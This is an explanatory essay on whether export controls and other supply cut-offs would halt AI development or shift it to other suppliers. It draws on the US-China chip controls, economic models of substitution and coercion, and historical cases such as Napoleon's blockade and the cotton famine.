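# Would a breakdown of cooperation between nations stop AI development or move it to other suppliers?

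## The claim, the objection and the supply chain behind AI

No country makes everything that advanced AI needs. American companies design most of the processors, a Taiwanese company manufactures them on Dutch machines with Japanese chemicals, and South Korean companies supply most of the memory. The researchers who train the models work in many countries. Any of these suppliers can stop supplying. A cut-off happens when a country stops providing others with a good, service or form of knowledge, whether by law, by war or by choice. The best-documented recent example is the series of export controls that the United States has applied to China since 2022. An export control is a law that requires a government licence to supply listed goods, software or services to listed foreigners.

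A cut-off can keep a technology from arriving within the period in question (a block), delay it, or relocate it to other suppliers. These outcomes can overlap. If a Chinese processor matches an American one three years late, the technology has been both relocated and delayed, and a delay becomes a block once it outlasts the period in question.

### The relocation claim

The relocation claim is that if one supplier withdraws, others will build what is missing and the technology will still arrive. Spelled out, it has four premises:

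1. The cut-off raises the reward for a substitute, which is a replacement made without the supplier that withdrew, whether or not it is as good.
2. Someone has the money and the people to build one.
3. Those people have the necessary knowledge or can get it.
4. They have enough time to finish before the date that matters.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, has argued along these lines for years. In written remarks to members of Congress on 1 December 2026, he said that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He explained why he thinks China could do so in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. China, he said, makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips, employs half of the world's AI researchers and has electricity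 to spare. AI work splits into many calculations that run side by side, so a company with weaker chips can "gang up" more of them, and cheap power makes up for their lower efficiency. Huang also holds that most advances in AI have come from better algorithms rather than raw hardware, which makes the researchers China's main asset.

Huang's case was weakest on timing. Patel argued that the next few years were critical because of models like Claude Mythos Preview, which the American AI company Anthropic had just withheld from general release over its skill at finding software vulnerabilities. Huang replied that the computing power that went into Mythos was already "abundantly available in China", without claiming that China would catch up within those years. If he is right, the deadline hardly matters, because China could build such a model without waiting for substitutes for Nvidia's chips.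 But Huang also said that Nvidia's chips were better than Chinese ones and that the United States had a hundred times more computing power than anywhere else. Patel asked how Nvidia could be so far ahead and yet so easy to replace, and Huang answered that buyers who lack a better choice take the only one they have. Both claims can be true only if the Chinese chips are a workable but inferior substitute, which leaves open how much their inferiority matters.

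Policy analysts with less at stake in Nvidia's sales make the same case. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, argues that the controls gave Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that now leads the country's AI chip industry, a market without its strongest foreign competitor. Chinese firms could not plan billion-dollar businesses around parts that the next rule might ban, so they invested in parts they could control. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds two examples of companies working around restrictions: the strong, cheap models of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone of 2023. Calcara and Meyers (2026), in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, recount that the phone contained a 7-nanometre chip that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made without the most advanced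 Dutch machines. (The nanometre figure is a label for a generation of chip manufacturing, and smaller numbers are newer.) Both examples are good evidence that Chinese firms can acquire knowledge that the controls were meant to keep from them, but weaker evidence of how much those firms can produce. The phone proves that SMIC could make the chip, but not how many it could make or how many it had to throw away. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit the computing resources of Chinese companies.

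In May 2025, Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen from almost 95% to 50%. By October he was telling an audience that it had gone from 95% to zero, as Fortune (2025) reported. These figures show that Nvidia lost sales, but not that Chinese buyers got as much computing power from the new sellers as they would have got from Nvidia. US policy was only partly responsible for the loss. Beijing had begun to steer buyers towards domestic chips by the time President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 processor to China, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026).

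### The objection

Critics of the relocation claim accept that a cut-off raises the reward for a substitute. Their doubt is whether a reward can produce the machines, the know-how or the years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the argument in January 2026. For Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, chips and the tools for making them are the greatest single bottleneck to powerful AI, and China is several years behind the United States in its ability to make frontier chips in quantity. He thinks it very likely that someone will build the decisive AI systems within those same years. Oddly enough, Amodei does not deny that the industry will relocate. China is set on having its own chip industry "one way or another", he wrote in the same month, and American sales would only help it along in the meantime. His case rests almost entirely on the calendar. (Neither man is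 disinterested. Nvidia wants the Chinese market, and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers.)

Patel, who told Huang that he was playing devil's advocate, cited estimates that China could produce about a tenth of the computing power that the United States had. He put Huawei's 910C processor at between a half and a third of Nvidia's H200 on calculating speed and memory. Huang replied that the Chinese use twice as many. Using more chips can make up for weaker ones, but only if factories can make two or three times as many, and Patel had been asking whether Chinese factories could do that. Patel also rejected a threshold beyond which extra chips stop mattering. More computing power trains a better model and runs more copies of it, so in his view a cut-off can matter even if it doesn't stop anyone.

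The Trump administration has divided along similar lines. *Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"* (Croucher, 2026) places Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent at the head of a camp that wants to deny China advanced technology, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at the head of one that wants to keep China dependent on it. Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Croucher points out that the denial camp needs to show only that controls raise costs and delay Chinese innovation, not that they can stop it forever. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has sided with this camp on chipmaking equipment, telling senators in June 2026 that the American lead "has to be sustained".

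The two sides are closer on this point than they sound. Castro grants that the controls have delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to accept less capable technology, but argues that a delay is worth little if it ends with a stronger competitor. Amodei could agree about the competitor and still want the delay. They disagree about how much a few years are worth, which depends on what one expects to happen in those years. Readers who want to know only whether the technology will arrive late don't need to resolve that disagreement.

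People who forecast AI timelines have had the same argument about a different supply cut-off. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimated the chance that, by 2043, AI would be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. It counted a Chinese invasion of Taiwan among the events that could derail progress, because Taiwan is home to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all advanced AI chips. A reader objected online that TSMC was not indispensable, since Samsung was only about one generation behind it and Intel perhaps two. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had never thought it was, but that many things would have to happen before another company could replace it. Nvidia would have to bid for Samsung's capacity, and Samsung would have to see how far it could get out of its existing contracts.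 Engineers from both companies would then have to adapt the chip designs to Samsung's process, make new masks (the stencils that carry the circuit pattern) and fix the early manufacturing faults. After that, new factories would be needed, since all of TSMC's other customers would also be looking for a manufacturer. None of these steps is impossible and money speeds up several of them, but some have to wait for others.

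Another forum exchange, from 2025, was about whether chips behave like an ordinary commodity. One side applied the economist's rule of thumb that a ban usually works as a large tax, so goods still go wherever they earn most. The other replied that a commodity has many producers and any barrel of oil will do, whereas only a handful of firms make advanced chips, using methods that took decades to develop. The first argument accurately describes finished chips, which are small, valuable and easy to move, and the second describes the ability to make them, which is hard to move.

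### What AI development needs and where it comes from

To train an AI model, a company adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called parameters, until its outputs improve. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which is done by specialised processors. Most of what follows is about how these processors are made, because that part of the supply chain is the longest and has the fewest suppliers.

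The supply chain begins with chip design. The four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, are all American, and Huawei is the leading designer in China. Their engineers lay out tens of billions of transistors using specialised software, and the American firms Cadence and Synopsys are prominent suppliers of it. The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others to sell. The foundry builds up the circuits in layers on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cuts it into separate dies. TSMC controls about 90% of the world's advanced chip manufacturing, according to the research group Epoch AI. Samsung can also make the newest generations of chips in volume, while MacroPolo, a research site on China's economy, lists SMIC as limited to 7 nanometres.

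A foundry draws the circuits with lithography machines, which project a pattern of light onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Immersion DUV machines are older but still widely used. EUV machines use light of a much shorter wavelength and print finer patterns. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, and according to MacroPolo, each one costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. ASML in turn depends on other suppliers. Calcara and Meyers describe how Washington, fearing that China would develop a lithography industry to rival the Dutch one, pressed European governments to control components as well, which would have affected the German firms Zeiss, Trumpf and BASF.

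Materials come from yet other places. Japan makes most of the photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. The web analysis *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026) puts Japan's share above 90%, though this figure is best taken as rough. China dominates rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and many kinds of equipment. In 2025, when the United States widened its controls, China responded by severely limiting rare-earth exports, and the two governments then suspended both measures. A country that cuts off supplies to another may therefore lose supplies in return.

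The processor also needs memory and packaging. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked in layers and placed beside the processor so that the processor doesn't sit idle waiting for data. Only three companies make it for the leading AI chips: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging then joins the processor dies and memory stacks on a common base so that data can pass quickly between them. The leading AI chips use TSMC's version, CoWoS. China is comparatively strong in more ordinary packaging, with firms such as JCET.

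A shortage at any of these stages limits the whole output. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four big American designers took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and more than 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies. Most of the dies went into other products, so packaging and memory limited the number of AI processors. Epoch AI also estimated that TSMC's packaging capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. High demand can evidently multiply supply quickly when the supplier already knows how to do the work, which gives some support to the relocation claim but doesn't show whether a new supplier could do the same.

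Finished processors go into data centres, buildings that hold many thousands of them and supply the electricity, cooling and fast connections that let them work as one machine. Castro says China has cheap power, builds quickly and has a great deal of unused computing capacity, and Huang told Patel that China has data centres that are fully powered but empty. If both are right, China does not lack power or buildings. Unused computing capacity may mean that a country has more chips than it needs, or that its developers want different ones.

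People and their knowledge are another input. Researchers devise the algorithms and run the experiments, and many of their methods spread through published papers. The engineers who keep a chip factory running learned much of what they know on the job, and nobody wrote it down. Huang's figure of half the world's researchers refers to AI researchers, who cannot replace TSMC's engineers.

The trained model that this supply chain produces can itself be an input. Its owner may keep it on private servers and sell access over the internet, which the owner or its government can withdraw. Or a developer may publish the parameters of an open-weight model, which anyone with enough hardware can then run, and nobody can recall the copies. China is a major supplier of open-weight models. Castro reports that in the year after DeepSeek released its R1 model, newly created Chinese models were downloaded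 more than those of any other country.

### Putting the question precisely

Whether export controls work depends first on who withdraws what, and from whom. If the United States alone stops selling chipmaking equipment to China while Japan and the Netherlands continue, Chinese factories may not need a Chinese-made substitute, because a competitor of the American supplier already sells one. For this reason, Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States cannot substantially slow China without the countries that make memory and manufacturing equipment. The United States persuaded Japan to restrict exports of key equipment in 2023, despite Japanese officials' worries about retaliation and lost customers.

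Even the party withdrawing cooperation can change within a year. Around the start of 2026, Washington approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's stronger processors, though not its best. Beijing then restricted purchases, and shipments came to less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its last reported quarter, according to Croucher. In November 2026, during the 11 days between the announcement of Huang's resignation and his reinstatement, Nvidia said it was "no longer shipping" the chip to China, AsiaOne reports. American law alone therefore does not explain the missing H200s.

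The dispute also depends on what counts as catching up. Patel distinguished between training one model with the abilities of Mythos and running a million copies of it. A country might manage to train the model and still lack the processors for the copies. Castro means a self-sustaining Chinese industry with its own chips, software and developers, which could take longer than either and would matter for longer. The controls could delay the million copies and hasten the industry, so Castro's evidence about Huawei's growth does not refute Amodei, nor does a Chinese shortage of chips this year refute Castro.

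The question also needs an explicit date. In the forum discussion of the 2043 forecast, the two sides eventually agreed that a delay of a few years would change the answer only if the technology was otherwise due shortly before the deadline. If it had been due in 2030, it would still have arrived well before the deadline despite the same delay. Because a longer deadline favours supporters of the relocation claim over those who doubt it, the date should be fixed before looking at the evidence. One question that could be settled is whether American controls on AI processors will keep Chinese companies from running a million copies of a model as capable as Mythos Preview before the end of 2028.

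That question is about China. The answer may be quite different if the question is when anybody, anywhere, will have such a model. A technology has arrived at the world level when it exists in some country, and at the country level when people in the excluded country can make it or use it, whichever the question specifies. The two can happen at different times because a supplier that loses one customer can often serve another. When packaging and memory limit the output of AI processors, as they did in 2025, Nvidia can sell in Texas a processor that it is barred from selling in Shanghai.

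American chip controls on China therefore have little or no effect on when AI first arrives in the world, though they may delay it inside China. The loss of Taiwan's foundries would delay AI worldwide, since both the American and the Chinese industries use them. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* leaves open which of the two would come out ahead. A ban on foreign use of an American model would come after the technology already existed, so its effect on each excluded country would depend on how soon people there could get an equivalent from another supplier or build one.

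## Why a cut-off creates an incentive, and what an incentive cannot supply

A cut-off makes something scarce. Its price rises wherever people can still buy it, and anyone who can replace it stands to make money.

### How much output falls when an input disappears

The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma), measures how easily firms replace one input with another when their relative price changes. If one input becomes 1% more expensive relative to the other, and firms then use 2% less of it relative to the other, σ is 2. If firms cannot change the mix at all, σ is zero. For example, a car factory that has run out of gearboxes cannot make more cars by using extra engines.

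For two inputs of equal weight, the standard formula with a constant elasticity is:

Y = (½Aʳ + ½Bʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, and A and B are the amounts of the two inputs. Before the cut-off, A and B are both 1, so Y is also 1. Suppose the cut-off removes 90% of A, leaving A at 0.1 and B at 1.

- If σ is 2, then r is ½ and output is (½ × √0.1 + ½)², or about 43% of its old level.
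- If σ is 0.5, then r is −1 and output is 1/(½ × 10 + ½), or about 18%.
- If no substitution is possible, output falls as far as the scarce input, to 10%.

When σ is 2, raising B to about 2.8 times its old level restores output fully. When σ is 0.5, adding B hardly helps, because A has become the limiting input and output cannot rise above 20% of its old level.

AI has no single elasticity of substitution, because the elasticity depends on which two inputs are being compared. When Huang says that Chinese companies can combine more of their weaker chips, he is in effect claiming a high elasticity between Nvidia's processors and Huawei's. Electricity might be a much poorer substitute for processors of any make, since it can't compute anything without them.

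The damage from losing an input also depends on its share of spending. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) applied the same kind of formula to the German economy and Russian gas. Gas was equivalent to about 1% of national spending. With no substitution, losing 20% of the gas would reduce output by 20%, however little Germany spent on gas. With an elasticity of only 0.05, the loss of output shrinks to 2.7%. Industry leaders who thought that nothing could replace gas therefore greatly overestimated the damage, even though they were almost right about the elasticity.

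That result is encouraging for the relocation claim, but it depends on the size of the cut. If 90% of the gas disappears instead of 20%, the same formula, with the same 1% weight and elasticity, gives output at about 13% of its old level. A little flexibility can cover a modest shortage of a minor input, but not the loss of nearly all of it. Processors also take up far more than 1% of an AI developer's budget.

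The results of such calculations depend heavily on the elasticity chosen. The critique *The 'Baqaee-Farhi approach' and a gas embargo* points out that economists estimate elasticities from ordinary price changes, which reveal little about a shock as large as an embargo. The formula is also an approximation that holds only near the starting point. *What if?*, an earlier study of the German case by Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2024), used an elasticity of 0.04 and put the loss from a 10% cut in energy at about 1.5% of national spending. With an elasticity of 0.01, the loss would be about 7%. Bachmann and colleagues accept that the right elasticity is hard to establish for very large changes. The worked example above likewise shows how much the answer depends on σ, and none of its three answers should be taken as a forecast for chips.

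Moll and colleagues add that a whole economy can usually substitute more easily than a single factory. A German firm that could not make ammonia without gas could buy ammonia from abroad, and so import the gas "embodied in" it. This helps only while somebody abroad is willing to sell, and a group of countries that withholds chips, memory and chipmaking machines together is trying to prevent such purchases. The economist Tarek Hassan (2023) notes in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* that predictions of this kind also assume that price signals and incentives survive the crisis. A government that holds down the price of a scarce chip, or hands out the supply by political favour, weakens the incentive that the relocation claim relies on.

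### Why substitution gets easier with time

Immediately after a cut-off, a factory's machines, contracts and designs are fixed. A glassmaker probably cannot switch a furnace from gas to oil overnight, but it can given enough months, and Moll and colleagues report that one did. Economists call this the Le Chatelier principle, which says that elasticities grow with the time people have to adjust. Bachmann and colleagues cite a survey of earlier estimates that put the elasticity for natural gas at about 0.18 within a year and 0.68 after that. In the example with two equal inputs and a 90% cut, raising the elasticity from 0.18 to 0.68 would nearly double output, from about 12% of its old level to about 23%.

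Scarcity affects what people try to invent as well as which known techniques firms choose, which economists call directed technical change. The British economist John Hicks suggested in 1932 that when an input becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Daron Acemoglu later built models with two opposing effects. The high price of a scarce input makes it more rewarding to invent something that saves it, while the larger market for an abundant input makes it more rewarding to improve technologies that use it. The price effect is stronger when the two inputs are hard to substitute for each other (σ below 1). An AI developer who cannot replace processors with anything else therefore has an especially strong reason to look for algorithms that need fewer of them.

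It is less clear whether such inventions close a gap between countries. A method that halves the computing needed to train a model helps developers in Shanghai, but once its inventors publish it, developers in California can use it on their larger stock of chips. The excluded country may reach a given level of ability sooner and still be just as far behind.

Practice lowers costs as well. In the 1930s, engineers in aircraft factories described the learning curve, in which the cost of a unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time a producer doubles the total number of units it has made. The cost of the nth unit is the cost of the first multiplied by n^(−b), where a larger b means faster learning.

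An invented example shows how this can keep a latecomer from catching up. Suppose costs fall by 20% each time a firm's total output doubles, and an established chipmaker has made 64 million chips while a newcomer has made 1 million. The established firm is six doublings ahead, so the newcomer's chips cost about 3.8 times as much to make. In an open market few people buy them, and the newcomer never gets the practice that would make them cheaper. If a cut-off removes the foreign chips, domestic buyers have to buy the newcomer's. At sales of 1 million a year, the newcomer's costs are 20% lower after one year, 36% lower after three and about half after seven. This is the mechanism behind Castro's complaint that the controls helped Huawei.

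At a constant 1 million chips a year, the newcomer would need 63 years to reach the established firm's present total, so its production has to grow fast. A closed market makes that possible only if a lack of customers was holding production back. If the newcomer already sells every chip it can make, and a shortage of machines or memory keeps it from making more, extra customers won't help it learn. While the chipmaker learns, the country's AI developers work with worse or more expensive chips, so a policy that helps the chip industry sets back AI development for some years.

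### Why power over a supply disappears quickly

Governments can respond to a cut-off before it happens. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant country, or hegemon, that threatens to withhold its inputs unless foreign firms and governments do as it asks. Its power over them is the difference between what they earn with access to those inputs and what they would earn without it, after adjusting their production as well as they can. A target would refuse any demand that cost it more than that difference. The idea goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman. According to *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026), he held that a country's dependence is determined by how well it could find substitutes if the trade stopped.

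Suppose a country buys an input from several foreign suppliers, and the hegemon controls a share ω (omega) of that spending. When the hegemon withdraws, the effective price of the input from abroad rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1))

where σ is now the elasticity between different foreign suppliers' versions of the input, and has to be above 1. Clayton and colleagues use an elasticity of 1.78 for financial services, which are hard to replace, and 6 for all other goods and services. Putting both into the formula gives these results:

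| Share the hegemon controls | Price multiplies by (σ = 1.78) | Price multiplies by (σ = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 370 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 47 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 19 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 8 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.1 |

A hegemon's power rises steeply as its control of a market approaches 100%. If its control of a hard-to-replace input falls from 95% to 80%, most of the price increase that a cut-off would cause disappears, even though the hegemon still supplies four-fifths of the market. This is why Clayton and colleagues think that a rival with only a tenth of the market can let a small or medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure. Allies matter for the same reason. In the same analysis, an American coalition that includes the euro countries, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea has far more power over many targets than the United States alone. If an important supplier leaves such a coalition,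 the coalition loses much more than that supplier's share of the power.

The result applies to China and AI processors only with some care. In the model, each target is small enough to buy as much as it likes from the remaining supplier without driving up the price. Chile could perhaps do that. But a supplier with a tenth of the world market would probably have to multiply its output to serve a buyer of China's size, and whether it can is disputed. The calculation fits third countries better. If China has chips to spare, even modest exports could greatly reduce American leverage over a country that needs only a few thousand of them.

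Countries that could be threatened reduce their dependence before anyone carries out a threat, because the worse a country's alternative, the more the hegemon can demand. Governments therefore subsidise domestic alternatives and restrict the foreign product, even when it is better. In the model, the domestic version becomes more productive as more domestic firms use it, much as with a learning curve. But it serves only one country, so it never reaches the scale of a global system. In the simplest version of the model, every country ends up cutting itself off entirely, and all of them would have been better off with neither the coercion nor the defences against it. The hegemon can gain by binding itself to coerce less, since other countries then have less reason to leave.

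Lifting a cut-off may therefore not end the search for a substitute. A buyer who expects the next government to reimpose the ban has good reason to keep paying for the inferior domestic product. Beijing's limits on H200 purchases after Washington agreed to the sales seem to fit this pattern, though ordinary industrial policy could have led to similar limits.

The model leaves out whether the country is able to make the alternative. In the model, home producers may be inefficient, but they can always produce. Clayton and colleagues list "time to build" among the features that future work could add, and their estimates deliberately set aside the very short run. *Economic Power in International Trade* remarks that Clayton and colleagues also do not ask where in the trade network a hegemon's power comes from. For advanced chips, much of that power comes from knowing how to do something that few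 others can.

### What money cannot buy at once

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, two scholars of military technology, wrote about weapons rather than chips in *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018). They argue that weapons have become so much more complex since the late nineteenth century that the best of them are now far harder to copy, even though globalisation and modern communications have helped knowledge spread. Their argument centres on tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that people pick up on the job. It contradicts the "advantage of backwardness", the common belief among scholars of international relations that a latecomer can catch up cheaply by copying the leader.

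Andrea and Mauro Gilli compare Germany's attempt to match the British navy between 1890 and 1915 with China's attempt to match American stealth fighters. China should have had the easier task because, as Andrea Gilli explained in an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, it had foreign investment, access to foreign technology through trade and a large espionage effort. If copying was still slow under those conditions, easy access to information is not enough to make it fast. The comparison can illustrate a trend, but two cases a century apart are too few to measure it.

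In the same interview, Mauro Gilli said that a stolen design may be out of date, contain instructions that make no sense to anyone who was not there, or omit how to produce a material or fit the parts together. Small errors, such as impurities in a cast turbine blade, cooling holes of slightly the wrong width, or the wrong water for rinsing a weld, then ruin the result. Many people each know only part of how to avoid these errors, so kidnapping one key engineer would achieve little. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Is China’s Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?*, conclude that "shortcuts will go only so far" and that a country has to go through long and expensive trial and error.

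The parts also have to improve together. Even a perfect component can corrode faster because of the metal next to it. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), a reply to one of their critics, the Gillis note that China lagged in jet engines and aerospace software as well as in stealth, and a fighter needs all of them.

Arithmetic shows why this is hard on a new industry. Suppose a product has to pass through 500 steps, any of which can spoil it. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, about 61% of the products work. If each succeeds 99% of the time, fewer than 1% do. If one supplier, responsible for 100 of the steps, then raises its success rate from 99% to 99.9% while the others stay at 99%, the share of working products rises from 0.7% to 1.6%, and the supplier's customer still has almost nothing to sell. Higher prices reward each supplier for improving only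 if the others improve too, which is one reason governments step in to coordinate them.

Chips, like fighters, are complex and made to tiny tolerances, but shortcomings matter less in chips. A foundry can throw away the dies that fail and sell the rest, whereas the pilot of a single-engine fighter depends on that engine working. Data centres also have no enemy designing countermeasures against their processors. Most importantly, the Gillis are writing about matching the best weapons in the world, and the relocation claim often needs less than that, since a slower processor still does useful work. Their argument is therefore stronger against the prediction that a country will soon equal the leader than against the prediction that it will have usable chips.

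### Replies to the Gillis

A company that offers enough money can acquire tacit knowledge by hiring a whole team of experienced engineers. This answers the point about the single kidnapped engineer better than the Gillis examples suggest. Hiring is probably the fastest way to acquire what documents leave out, but it has limits. The team knows how to use its previous machines and materials, which a cut-off may have made unavailable. Its knowledge of its old employer's work also becomes dated, because the employer keeps learning after the team leaves.

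Followers also have the advantage of knowing that a method works. The pioneers of a new chipmaking method had to spend years on it without being sure it would succeed, and had to pay for the approaches that failed. A follower can skip those approaches and can justify a large budget to its own government by pointing to a working example. This shortens the search for the right approach, but it helps less with the long job of removing small faults, which differ from factory to factory. The Gillis say this part of the work has grown.

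The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) criticizes the Gillis on different grounds. If technology alone kept rivals from catching up, governments would hardly need export controls, which exist because firms and third countries would otherwise pass the technology on. The article faults the Gillis for saying little about the arms trade as a way for technology to spread. The criticism is fair, and it supports both sides of the argument about cut-offs. It suggests that knowledge spreads more easily than the Gillis allow, but much of that spread happens through purchases of equipment and parts, which a thorough cut-off stops.

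China's own practice suggests that copying is worth something. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) describes the Chinese military's approach as "absorptive", meaning that it spends most of its technical effort on adopting inventions from elsewhere, by purchase, reverse engineering and theft. A military would be unlikely to keep this up for decades if it gained nothing, though it could improve steadily without ever catching up. The Gillis do not deny that copying brings improvement. They argue that imitation has become much harder, which delays countries that rely on it, but they expect that some may catch up with time.

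### Inferring capability from spending

Mauro Gilli said that he and his co-author most often heard the objection, mainly from political scientists, that where there is a political will, there is a way. He answered with the example of China's jet engines. China had worked on the type used in fighters since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in the previous decade. In 2019, he said, its most advanced engines were still exploding in ground tests, and its engineers could not work out why.

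A large national chip fund shows that a government wants a substitute, but not that it will get one. The money can buy machines that are for sale, hire people who are willing to move, and keep a loss-making factory open while its staff learn, but it cannot buy a machine that no permitted supplier sells or shorten each year of practice to a month. Early failures don't prove that the money was wasted, because they are an expected part of the learning it pays for. Gilli's engine example shows how long the work had taken up to 2019, but it doesn't show that the work would never succeed.

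Better evidence is how many units a factory delivers, how well they perform, and what share of them work. Comparing these figures over several years also shows whether the producer is still learning or is held back by a missing input that more spending cannot replace.

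## Checking the claim against earlier cut-offs

Before studying a new cut-off in detail, forecasters start from a base rate. Here, that is the share of comparable earlier cut-offs in which the excluded country had a substitute within a given number of years. They then adjust the estimate up or down for whatever is special about the new case.

The rate depends on when one starts and stops counting. Britain tested an atomic bomb six years after an American law ended nuclear cooperation, but eleven years after it began its own research project in 1941. The end point matters because a first working copy usually arrives long before a product as good as the supplier's.

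The most precise evidence comes from natural experiments, in which an event hit some regions, industries or scientists harder than others for reasons unrelated to their prospects. The less affected ones show roughly what would have happened to the rest without the event.

### Factories and inventors react quickly

Britain mechanised cotton spinning first, and by 1790 it had about 18,000 spinning jennies to France's 900. In late 1806, Napoleon banned British goods from continental Europe. Although the ban came from the buyers' side, it left French weavers in much the same position as if Britain had stopped selling them yarn.

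Smuggling weakened the ban more in some regions than in others. Smugglers found it hard to reach northern France, so much of the trade went through Gibraltar, Malta and Spain. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2015) used shipping reports to work out the cheapest route from London to each department of the French Empire before and during the wars. On average, the effective distance rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres of overland travel, and it rose most in the north-west. Juhász compared the number of mechanical spindles per thousand inhabitants in 88 departments in 1803 and 1812. A department at the 75th percentile of lost access gained more spindles than one at the 25th, and the predicted difference was about as large as the average department's capacity in 1812. Wool and leather, which France traded less with Britain, showed no such pattern.

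Across the empire, the number of spindles rose 3.7-fold, from 380,000 to about 1.4 million. The advantage outlasted the blockade. Each extra spindle that a department had in 1812 because of protection led to about three extra in 1840 and five or six in 1887. In the version published in 2018, Juhász adds that these departments had higher industrial output per head until the second half of the century, but not later.

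French customers paid for this growth. In the northern department of Eure, yarn cost two to three times what it had cost in London before the blockade. The mills that grew most did not adopt more modern types of machine any faster than the others. Part of the northern gain may have come at the expense of the south, where smuggled yarn kept arriving and modern firms went bankrupt, so a comparison between regions cannot show how much the blockade enlarged the industry as a whole.

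France also had the technology before the blockade began. Britain banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843, but the French had partly got round this earlier cut-off. A mill owner in Toulouse recruited 12 engineers from Britain, and the royal government paid the wages of at least 100 foreign machine builders. The machines were cheap, with an early jenny costing about seven weeks of a spinner's wages. So the blockade brought customers to French producers who already had a working machine and some training in how to use it. Castro describes American controls helping Huawei in a similar way, but the French case is weak evidence about a country that cannot get the machine. Juhász told the American Economic Association (2017) that arguments for protecting young industries "really only work for countries not at the technology frontier". She also thinks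 that companies can now move people and technology across borders much more easily, so a modern follower might catch up faster than France did.

In 1861, the American Civil War and the Northern blockade of Southern ports cut off most of British manufacturers' raw cotton. The United States had supplied 77% of their cotton in 1860 and India 17%. Indian cotton was the only substitute available in quantity, but it was dirtier and had shorter fibres, and existing machines either failed to remove its seeds or cut up the fibres.

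Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, tested whether inventors worked on exactly those problems. He sorted British patents from 1855 to 1876 by type of machine and compared the three types that mattered most for Indian cotton with 19 other types of spinning and preparation machinery. During the war, patents for the three types rose to between 3.1 and 3.5 times the number predicted from the trend in the others. Their share of all these patents rose from around 5% to more than 15%, then fell to 6% by 1867.

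Inventors began with simple improvements in the first year. Patents for cotton gins, which remove the seeds, did not peak until 1863 and 1864. Hanlon suggests this was partly because British engineering firms had little experience of making gins. One large firm, Dobson & Barlow, had sold no gins before the war and then went through four designs in about four years. It also took orders to alter at least 1,085 carding machines that mills already owned.

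The inventions seem to have worked. Hanlon estimates that mills at first wasted 22% of the Indian cotton they used, compared with 9.6% of other cotton, and that waste of Indian cotton had fallen to between 15.5% and 17.9% by 1866–68. Indian cotton also recovered its old price relative to American cotton while it was still far more plentiful than before, which suggests that mills had come to value it more. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton, which inventors largely ignored, stayed cheap relative to American cotton.

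Even so, the industry's output fell by as much as half during the war, and hundreds of thousands of mill hands lost their jobs or worked short hours. This happened although Britain had the world's leading textile machinery industry and inferior Indian cotton was already on sale. After the war, American cotton slowly regained its market, and by the late 1870s India's share of British cotton imports had fallen to its pre-war level. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably a developer who rewrites software to get more out of weaker chips. Hanlon's evidence suggests that such work starts almost at once, but a large shortage can do most of its damage before the work pays off.

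### Knowledge takes longer

After the First World War, American chemical companies gained the legal right to use their foreign rivals' inventions, a right that few excluded buyers ever get. German firms had dominated the field, holding 70% of the American patents granted for synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. The US government confiscated more than 4,500 enemy-owned chemical patents and, from 1919, licensed 727 of them to American firms.

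Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, followed 128,953 patents across 7,248 narrow fields of chemistry from 1875 to 1939. In the 336 fields where American firms had taken at least one licence, American inventors afterwards produced about 0.15 more patents per field each year than in other fields. This was an increase of nearly 25% on the average of 0.62, though Moser and Voena's summary estimate is 20%. French inventors, who could not use the licences, showed no such increase. The firms chose which patents to license, so the fields were not a random sample, but Moser and Voena got similar results when they compared fields by which patents had been available to license.

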